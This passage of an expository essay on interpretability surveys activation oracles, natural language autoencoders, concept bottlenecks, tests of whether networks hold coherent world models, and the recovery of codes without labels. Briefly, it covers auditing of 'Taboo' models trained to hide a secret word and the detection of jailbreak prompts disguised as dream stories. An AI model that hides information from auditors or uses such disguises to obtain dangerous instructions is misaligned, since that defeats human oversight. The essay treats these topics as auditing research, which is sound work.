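Researchers can also train the translator on questions whose answers they already know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in activations and a question in English, and to answer the question. Some of the training questions were about conversations in which a model had secret instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The oracles also learned to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from, which provides unlimited data without labelling.

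Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracles on models unlike those used in training. Twenty were "Taboo" models, each of which gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. An oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles did at least as well as every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

A researcher can ask an oracle about exactly what they want to know, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might guess a plausible answer. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence. One did so when an early version of Opus 4.6 kept answering English prompts in Russian, and those mentions led Anthropic to find faulty training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small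 changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10 percent, and the oracles confidently made things up. On questions without known answers, an oracle might also have learned to report what a person would believe about a situation instead of what the model represents.

Both kinds of translator face an objection that researchers call *text inversion*. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a translator could use an activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text. Its answers would be sensible but wouldn't reveal anything about the model that the text didn't.

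The Taboo models provide some evidence against this, since the secret word never appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 such models without retraining them, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. But a good reader might guess some of the words from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of the text by subtracting the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and describing only the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

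Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using either the text or descriptions of its own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, so the descriptions contained information that the model had picked up but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, which suggests that a translator is most useful when no stronger model is available to read the same text, as may be the case for the most capable models.

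### A bottleneck that people can inspect

A translator's answer would be easier to trust if people could see what it was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a short list of concepts between the activations and the translator. An encoder turns each token's activation vector a into a simplified version:

a′ = E × TopK(Wa + b)

W and b give a score for each of 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and E turns the remaining scores back into a vector. A second model, the decoder, receives these vectors and a question but not the original activations, so it has to rely on the concepts the encoder picked. The encoder has to pick concepts that are useful for many different questions, because it doesn't receive the question.

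The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder read activations from 16 tokens of a passage, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions on the model's assumptions about its users.

One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a story about a dream, the decoder identified the danger in 50 percent of cases, and no other method reached 30 percent. But with another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so sixteen concepts per token evidently carried too little information. The concepts became easier to interpret with more training data, but improved little after about 100 million tokens.

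The bottleneck is most useful when the decoder's answer is surprising. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is to protect the user, but about half the time the decoder's explanations cited the model's concern about legal liability. Huang and colleagues checked the active concepts and found a legal concept among the strongest in 48 of 50 cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because that concept's label also includes full stops and references to the future. A better example is Llama's mistake of calling 9.11 greater than 9.9. The decoder's explanations sometimes mentioned dates, date concepts were active in over 90 percent of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected such mistakes by suppressing neurons for dates.

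Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, defends the whole approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks researchers who concentrate on measurable safety problems neglect how networks build complex things out of simpler ones, and that those who want to understand networks completely from the bottom up may be attempting the impossible. He proposes instead to choose a task, such as predicting the effects of interventions, that an AI assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, and then to train the assistant on a huge amount of data.

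On this view, the assistant would understand the network and people would need only a readable summary. Sparse lists of features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they match how the network works. Steinhardt suggests that a bottleneck could also pass on logical formulas, which would show which concepts are present and how they relate.

The argument depends on finding tasks that can't be done in an easier way. Predicting text is a doubtful choice, because a decoder can do well by reconstructing the earlier text and continuing it. Predicting how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt seems more demanding. But Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study which found that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did this no better than a model that saw only the transcript. They suggest that activations may hold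 little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### How much of the model a translator can read

These methods are global in the sense that a verbalizer can describe any activation from its layer, whatever the text is about, whereas a feature has to be in a dictionary before anyone can look for it. The verbalizer's descriptions can also include things nobody thought to ask about.

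In other ways its scope is narrow. A standard verbalizer reads one token at one layer and writes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens for a single layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once and a summary of earlier positions. The extra layers helped it detect concepts that were clearer in early layers, and the summary helped it date books. It was still trained to reconstruct only one layer, so training did not directly reward it for mentioning anything else.

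An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and that remainder may contain what matters to an auditor. More training won't necessarily add it to the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training went on, the reconstructions kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about the methods a model used for maths problems.

A translator doesn't produce a rule, either. It stores any regularities it has learned in its own weights, which are as hard to read as the original model's. A working translator is also poor evidence for a common format. A verbalizer is as big as the model it describes and starts with the same weights, so it could learn a thousand unrelated codes separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently show how representations are arranged, how they combine across layers or what algorithms the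 model uses.

Like a probe, a translator reads only activations, so most of the model's stored knowledge is out of its reach as well.

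## Whether networks hold one coherent world model

Whole-model decoding is useful only if the network has one world model, whose parts fit together and which the network uses whenever it is relevant. A translator could be useful even if the network used many unrelated codes. Sceptics doubt that training produces such a model, because a network can make excellent predictions without one.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The program has no information about the board, even though its moves look like good evidence that it keeps track of the board.

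### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To look for this problem in real networks, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on New York taxi records. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks received only the start, the destination and a list of turns such as north or east. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes to imitate the effect of traffic, and a third on random walks.

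All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new journeys. Linear probes could read the current intersection from the activations at least 91 percent of the time.

The new tests compared pairs of routes. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions can follow both. A network with a single map should therefore treat them alike, and the *compression* score measures how often a network does so. The *distinction* scores use pairs in which some directions are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

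| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Nearly shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is strict. Two routes to the same situation have no real differences, so a single false difference reduces the score for that pair to zero. A network whose map is good except for a few small errors could still score badly.

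To find out how bad the maps were, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one from 6,400 journeys generated by the network trained on random routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a journey required one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct journeys at the same rate as the network's, the reconstruction was much closer to the real map, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map.

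Another test forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 percent for the network trained on shortest routes. When the chance was 10 percent, the share fell to 8 percent. But the network trained on random routes still completed 97 percent of journeys when half its turns were replaced. Its map was the one with the flyovers, so a network can handle detours well even when its map is wrong in many places.

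The difference between the networks makes sense, because a network trained only on shortest routes has little chance to learn what to do after a wrong turn. What a network is trained to predict also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the same taxi test and found that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision.

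Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both kinds of test, while one trained on championship games did badly. They also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53.

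### Orbits without Newton's laws

A network that performs only one task may not need a general model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

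In Newton's physics, a planet's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, each copy should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. The copies often didn't, and they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

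They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity, which follows the rule:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers found five different formulas for the network's predictions on five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

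Vafa and colleagues supplied two values of the force for each test orbit, which is enough to allow for the planet's unknown mass. Without these values the test could be unfair, because a light planet's orbit doesn't reveal its mass. A heavier planet at the same distance would move in almost the same way but feel a stronger force. In another experiment, on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor.

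The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. A formula fitted to bad predictions will probably be strange, so the network need not contain five separate laws of gravity. The network could also hold Newton's quantities in a form that is hard to use with only a little fine-tuning. Or it may have learned something closer to Kepler's description of the planets' ellipses, which predicts orbits without using forces.

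The researchers fine-tuned an Othello network to write out the whole board. Even when it got discs wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. A decoder built only to recover boards might therefore miss the categories that the network relies on.

Training on Othello didn't help a transformer organise new tasks around the board. Researchers measured how consistently a network gives the same answer for move sequences that lead to the same board, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

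### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe the kind of disorder that the sceptics suspect. They call a representation *fractured* if it stores the same idea in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled* if ideas that should be separate interfere with each other. They hypothesise that the usual way of training networks tends to produce both.

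Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One of these networks draws a skull, and the researchers trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could see every step of the drawing. In the bred network, the neurons' pictures become symmetric early on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the final output, and changing a weight distorts the skull without any meaningful pattern. Someone who worked out how this network draws the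 left eye would have to start again for the right eye.

To check whether the trained network only looks disordered when examined neuron by neuron, Kumar and colleagues also looked at other combinations of neurons and changed many weights together. The disorder remained. A bigger problem is that the network had to draw only one picture, so it gained nothing from a general idea of a face. The researchers say that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, or just more fractured ones with fewer errors.

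Kumar and colleagues find signs of fracture in language models too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that it may have learned a general rule for counting or just enough special rules to hide the problem, and correct answers alone can't show which.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a Claude model and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by a rule for rough sizes, in which "around 40" plus "around 50" gives "around 92". DISCOVER and the J-space swaps also worked poorly on numbers, so arithmetic may be a bad place to look for a common format.

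### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Edits to stored facts test coherence more directly. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact by changing one weight matrix in an MLP. It replaces the matrix W with

W + u ⊗ v

where v responds to activations for the subject of the fact, such as the Eiffel Tower, and u moves the output towards the new answer, such as Rome. The edited model put the tower in Rome even when the wording of the question was different. But the edit did not change what the model said about Rome. A question about the sights of Rome doesn't produce the activations that v responds to, so the new piece has almost no effect on the answer. Meng and colleagues noted that such associations have a direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits.

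Cohen and colleagues studied these *ripple effects* in 2023 with about 5,000 edits. For example, if an edit changes who a person's mother is, the facts about that person's siblings and grandparents may have to change as well. The editing methods often failed to make such changes. A simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, did better.

Language models can have the same problem without any editing. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer questions that require "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. When the original statement is in the prompt, models can usually work out the reverse.

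These failures made Ruthenis doubt that the models of the time had a unified world model, but they are weaker evidence against a common format. If two records in the weather archive give different temperatures for the same station and time, at least one is wrong, but anyone who knows the format can read both. A language model could likewise store "the tower is in Paris" and "the sights of Paris include the tower" in two places in the same format. Changing one would then not change the other.

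Changing activations can have wider effects than editing weights. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in Claude's J-space, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed. ROME changes one route to a stored fact, while the J-space swap changes a concept that several operations are about to use. So a model's current representations may be much more consistent than its stored knowledge.

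### The right coordinates for a board

Most of these tests compare a network with a description that people chose in advance. If the comparison fails, the network may be incoherent, or the description may be wrong. Othello-GPT is an example of the second, since linear probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong with the labels "black" and "white" but under 1 percent with "mine" and "yours".

A short equation explains why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

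c = t × m

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them. If the network represents m along a fixed direction, a linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t to get the colour. A researcher who probed only for "black" and "white" could therefore mistake a very simple code for a complicated one.

Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two games lead to the same board, which renaming the discs doesn't change. But the test also measures whether the network uses the board when it learns a new task, and a network can have a board that is easy to read without using it for everything.

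Othello-GPT represents the current position in a common format, but it may calculate that position with many local rules. Researchers who examined the model found rules such as "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as 'theirs'". This rule works for one line of squares, whereas a person would use the same rule for every line.

### One map for every belief

Some of the best evidence for a coherent internal state comes from networks trained on data from a fully known source. In 2024, Shai and colleagues generated such data with *hidden Markov processes*, in which a machine moves at random between hidden states and prints symbols that depend on its state. The *belief state* of an observer who sees only the symbols is the set of probabilities for the hidden states, given all the symbols so far.

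For example, a machine might have two states, A and B. In state A it prints "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol it has a 10 percent chance of switching states. If both states are equally likely at the start and the machine prints "a", the probability that it was in A is 0.8. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it's in A now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "a" raises this to 0.84, while a "b" lowers it to 0.43.

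With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For the main process that Shai and colleagues studied, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict the symbols and fitted one linear map from its residual stream to the triangle:

b = Wh + c

Here h is the activation vector, b is the correct belief, and W and c stay the same for every sequence. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the network had received only symbols.

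This comes close to whole-model decoding for a very small world. The researchers use the same W and c for every belief, and can read beliefs for sequences they left out of the fitting. The result also means that the network keeps more than its prediction of the next symbol. Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. For a process with such beliefs, Shai and colleagues recovered the beliefs by combining activations from several layers, because the final layer alone didn't keep all the differences between them.

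In 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the beliefs in a transformer's intermediate layers can differ from the exact beliefs an ideal observer would hold. The observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes many symbols in parallel, which distorts the beliefs in a predictable way. A decoder would then have to account for how the network calculates a belief as well as what the belief is about.

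Shai and colleagues found the map W because they knew the hidden states and could calculate the right belief for every sequence. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for ordinary text, so the same method can't be applied directly to a language model, even if the model does have such a map.

### Networks built to simulate games

Some networks are built explicitly to model an environment. IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict the next images of a video game from earlier images and the player's actions, so that another system can practise inside the simulation. IRIS turns each image into a sequence of tokens from a learned list and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates each new image by gradually removing noise.

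In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang trained probes on both networks for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the score and the positions of objects, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Moving the activations along the probes' directions changed the predictions in a related way, so the networks seem to use this information. In IRIS, some attention heads concentrated on tokens that contained game objects, and removing those tokens had an unusually large effect.

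This is evidence that two very different designs can both represent a game's state roughly linearly, but Zhang fitted the probes to each network separately, so it isn't evidence that the networks encode it in the same way. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers a common interface for such networks, so that researchers can write an analysis once and run it on several designs. The interface standardises how researchers access the activations, but not what the activations mean. Breakout and Pong also have only a few objects each, which makes a compact description of the whole game much easier to find than one for the contents of a language model.

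### When an agent must contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. They define a world model as the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that an action a in state s leads to state s′. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, thought that intelligent behaviour needed no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

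The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and can see the whole state. The agent must also accept complicated goals, such as "reach A, then B, then return to A" or "do either this or that". For any goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent.

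The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever releases a ball 30 percent of the time, but only the agent has experience with the lever. A researcher asks it to pull the lever ten times and get either at most r balls or more than r balls, whichever it prefers. The agent's first move reveals its choice. A perfect agent will aim for "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2. It switches at r = 3, because the chance of getting three balls or fewer is 65 percent. The switch shows that about three balls in ten pulls is typical, so the probability must be about 30 percent.

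With more pulls the estimate becomes more precise. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a 50 percent chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. For an event with a 1 percent chance, the limit at n = 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability. A very capable agent can therefore lack accurate knowledge of rare events.

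Richens and colleagues also show that agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. Such an agent can choose perfectly even though the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. In the team's experiments with 20 states and five actions, the extraction still worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment.

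The procedure doesn't require looking inside the agent, so the theorem does not determine the format of the agent's knowledge. One agent might keep a table of probabilities and another a separate rule for each goal, but if they make the same choices, the procedure returns the same world model for both. A large enough collection of local rules could therefore be consistent with both the theorem and the sceptics' view. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover how the environment works, not the model that the agent itself uses.

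The procedure is still interesting as an alternative to decoding, since it could extract a world model without anyone understanding the code. But the researcher has to list the states in advance and ask about each transition separately. Even the environment in the experiments has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is often said to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under the theorem, an agent that always takes the same action would count as a model, and Li and colleagues doubt that its assumptions hold in real settings. In 2021, John Wentworth published a stronger version, the Gooder Regulator theorem, in which the regulator must store information from its observations before it receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied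 enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance must have a different value for each distribution P(S | X), where S is the state of the system and X is what the regulator has observed.

These distributions are belief states, like the ones in Shai and colleagues' experiments. But Wentworth's theorem doesn't require the memory to arrange them in a triangle or any other sensible shape. The memory could number them in random order. The linear map that Shai and colleagues found comes from how transformers learn and doesn't follow from the theorem.

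### Where a single model is most likely

The evidence for coherence is strongest when the world is small and the training data cover most of what can happen in it. The transformer in the fractal experiment had practically unlimited data from a simple machine, and the more coherent Othello network had learned from random games. Networks trained only on expert games or shortest routes did much worse, probably because their training data contained few unusual situations. People write most text for a purpose, so in this respect it resembles shortest routes more than random routes, although there is far more of it and it covers the same facts from many angles.

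The kind of network also matters. Vafa and colleagues compared networks on tracking an object that moves along a line with five positions. An LSTM, which carries one running summary from each step to the next, scored 0.78 for treating alike any sequences of moves that end at the same position, and 0.92 for telling apart sequences that end at different ones. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Training may push an LSTM harder to keep its summary consistent because everything has to pass through it, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier moves.

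Evidence on newer language models is mixed. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which follows up Kumar and colleagues' work, reports simple, regular patterns in language models' activations for some topics, which it interprets as a sign of good representations. It finds more striking evidence of fracture in older or smaller models, but warns that combining many jumbled rules could mask fractures in modern ones. Morris and colleagues argue that language models memorise their data until there is enough of it for the model's size, and only then start to generalise. If this is right, making a model bigger without adding data could make it less coherent.

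The seating puzzles tested models from GPT-4's generation, so those models' low scores may not apply to current ones. The more recent swaps in Claude's J-space suggest that coherence varies by subject, with countries sharing a format that numbers don't. This would suit a decoder that covers one subject at a time. It could learn the format for places once and use it for every country, but would have to start again for arithmetic.

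## Whether a code can be recovered without labelled examples

Even if a network keeps everything in one format, researchers still have to work out what that format is. Shai and colleagues could use the correct beliefs as labelled examples, but nobody has a complete set of such examples for a large language model.

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis remarks that breaking an encryption is different from learning to translate another language, but leaves the subject for another post. One difference is that a codebreaker usually knows what language the hidden message is in, and can recognise the right key because it produces readable sentences. Someone who finds tablets in an unknown language can guess what the signs mean, but has much less to check the guesses against.

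### Data that look the same after a rotation

Suppose a network stores the temperature, x, and the air pressure, y, each as a difference from its average. Suppose also that the two are independent, vary by the same amount, and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In suitable units, the probability density of a pair of readings is

p(x, y) = (1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2)

This depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the average, so on a graph the readings form a round cloud. Now suppose the network stores two mixtures instead:

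u = 0.6x + 0.8y and v = 0.6y − 0.8x

This rotates the cloud by about 53 degrees. For example, the reading (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both points are 5 units from the origin. Since u² + v² always equals x² + y², the new cloud is just as round, and u and v are also independent Gaussian variables. Any other angle would give the same result. No method can therefore recover the original axes from the stored numbers alone, however many readings there are.

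The problem disappears if the variables are uniform, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. The readings then fill a square, and a rotation produces a tilted square whose sides are still parallel to the original directions. A researcher can find these directions by looking for the rotation that makes the two coordinates independent. The coordinates are dependent when the square stands on one corner, because a reading with the largest possible first coordinate must have a second coordinate of zero. In 1994, Pierre Comon showed that this approach works for linear mixtures of independent variables if at most one variable is Gaussian.

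The researcher still can't tell which variable came first, which direction is positive, or what the units were. Mathematicians call hidden variables *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine everything about them except details like these. Decoding requires those details, though. Without them, the researcher has two separate quantities but doesn't know which one is the temperature or whether a larger number means warmer.

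### Assumptions that make a code recoverable

A network's code may also be nonlinear, and then even uniform variables can't be recovered from the readings alone. We can stretch each variable in the square of readings until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the resulting round cloud, and squeeze both variables back to uniform. The readings fill the same square as before and the two new variables are independent, but each now depends on both temperature and pressure. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that nonlinear mixtures always have infinitely many solutions like this. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that deep-learning methods for separating hidden factors without labels have the same problem without assumptions about both the method and the data.

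Several kinds of assumption can help, and the weather readings show why:

- **Time structure.** If temperature changes slowly and pressure changes quickly, a mixture of them changes at both speeds.
- **Several environments.** If temperature varies more in spring than in summer but pressure doesn't, the cloud stretches along the temperature axis in spring.
- **Interventions.** Heating the air around the station moves the readings along the temperature axis.
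- **Sparsity.** If usually only one of the variables differs from its average, the readings form a cross whose arms are the axes.

Nonlinear codes need stricter versions of these assumptions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training may do part of the work. They write z for the hidden variables behind an image, g for the process that turns these into an image, and f for the network that turns the image into activations. Both g and f are nonlinear. But according to a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, a network that has learned to classify images perfectly, in the sense of reaching the lowest possible training loss, undoes the nonlinearity of g:

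f(g(z)) = Φz

Here Φ is a fixed table of multipliers, so the activations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with an image network's activations for one picture of an elephant and another of a pink ball. Adding the two activation vectors gives approximately the activations for a picture of both, whereas adding the pictures themselves would produce a blur.

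Sparsity can then separate the mixture. If there are N hidden variables and at most K are active at once, the theory of compressed sensing says that M activations are enough to recover them when, leaving out a constant factor,

M > K log(N/K)

With a million variables, 100 of them active, the right-hand side is about 920, well below the 2,880 activations in gpt-oss-120b's residual stream. With 1,000 active, it rises to about 6,900, so 2,880 activations are too few. This formula assumes that the researcher knows Φ. In practice, they have to learn it from the activations, which a sparse autoencoder is meant to do.

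The two results don't fully fit together, because the theorem about training assumes as many activations as hidden variables, whereas sparse coding is needed because there are fewer activations than variables. Klindt and colleagues also cite a proof that ordinary sparse autoencoders can't recover the variables as well as the theory allows, because their encoders are too simple. This may be one reason autoencoders don't always find the same features in different networks.

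Since nobody knows the true hidden variables, Klindt and colleagues suggest judging a recovered code by how interpretable it is, on the assumption that a true variable makes more sense to people than a mixture of variables. In one test, people pick the word that doesn't belong in a list. But in "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it's about operating systems. A feature's score can therefore depend on the context people have in mind as well as on the feature.

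### What an interpreter has to work with

Researchers can choose a neural network's inputs and their order, compare texts on different subjects, and change any activation or weight, which gives them far more than a fixed set of readings. They can also study the rest of the network, which uses the code correctly whenever the network works well. If a later layer responds to one direction but not another, that gives information about the code that the activations alone might not.

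These advantages only roughly match most of the assumptions in the list. In theory, the most useful interventions change one hidden variable at a time, but a researcher who doesn't know the code can't be sure of doing this. Moving the weather readings along u, for instance, changes temperature and pressure together. Editing the input has the same problem, since replacing "king" with "queen" changes both the person's sex and the word's spelling.

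Language models are also easier to decode because they take in and produce words. The Jacobian lens takes its vocabulary from the model's output, but this doesn't help much with information the model uses without putting it into words.

### Translating between codes without paired texts

A second network can also help. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, but two such models usually give the same text completely different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without being given both models' vectors for any text.

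In the scenario vec2vec addresses, someone has stolen a database of vectors. They don't know which model produced the vectors and can't run it, but they can run another embedding model on any text. vec2vec learns one function, F₁, that translates the stolen vectors into the second model's format, and another, F₂, that translates in the opposite direction. Both translations go through a shared intermediate format.

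During training, another network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this difficult. This alone wouldn't be enough, because the translator could produce realistic vectors for the wrong texts. So the training also requires a round trip to return the original vector,

F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x

and requires vectors that were similar before translation to be similar afterwards. In one test, the full method matched 91 percent of texts correctly, but removing either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced this to zero.

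The method depends on the vectors forming an irregular cloud. If both models produced round Gaussian clouds, every rotation would pass all these tests equally well, so the tests could not distinguish the right one.

Jha and colleagues trained their translator on a million short passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They translated new vectors and looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different underlying networks, the closest vector belonged to the right text 82 to 100 percent of the time. Without translation, the success rate was close to zero. The translated vectors were approximate. Their average cosine similarity to the correct vectors was 0.74 to 0.87, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Models built on the same underlying network produced such similar vectors that matching almost always worked without translation.

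On medical records, which were quite unlike the training texts, the translators' success rate fell to between 1 and 60 percent for models built on different networks. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. Training was also unreliable, with only 3 of 15 runs on a pair of unrelated models reaching 80 percent accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues therefore chose the best of several runs, but anyone with an unknown code would have to choose without knowing the right answers. Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations.

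vec2vec is good evidence that the geometry of a code can be enough to match it to another. But it matches summaries of whole texts, and embedding models all learn to put similar texts close together, so it isn't very surprising that their geometry is similar. The intermediate activations of a language model have many other uses and may match less well.

### Whether networks converge on one representation

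Jha and colleagues present their result as support for a strong version of the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. The original version, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, predicts that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they get larger and learn from more data, even if one learns from text and another from images. If this is right, much of what is learned in decoding one network could help decode others.

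Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, then the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average overlap:

s = (number of neighbours in both lists) / k

where k is the length of each list. If two of an image's ten neighbours also appear in the caption's list, the score for that pair is 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had higher scores.

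*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse similarities. With so few images, a picture of a car may have no close match, so both models pick any other vehicle. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million images, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

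The score stayed about the same when the lists grew with the collection to always cover 1 percent of it. The models' representations therefore match on broad categories but not on fine details. Longer captions helped, but with little improvement beyond 100 to 250 words, so the captions' lack of detail can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine details consistently but arrange them differently.

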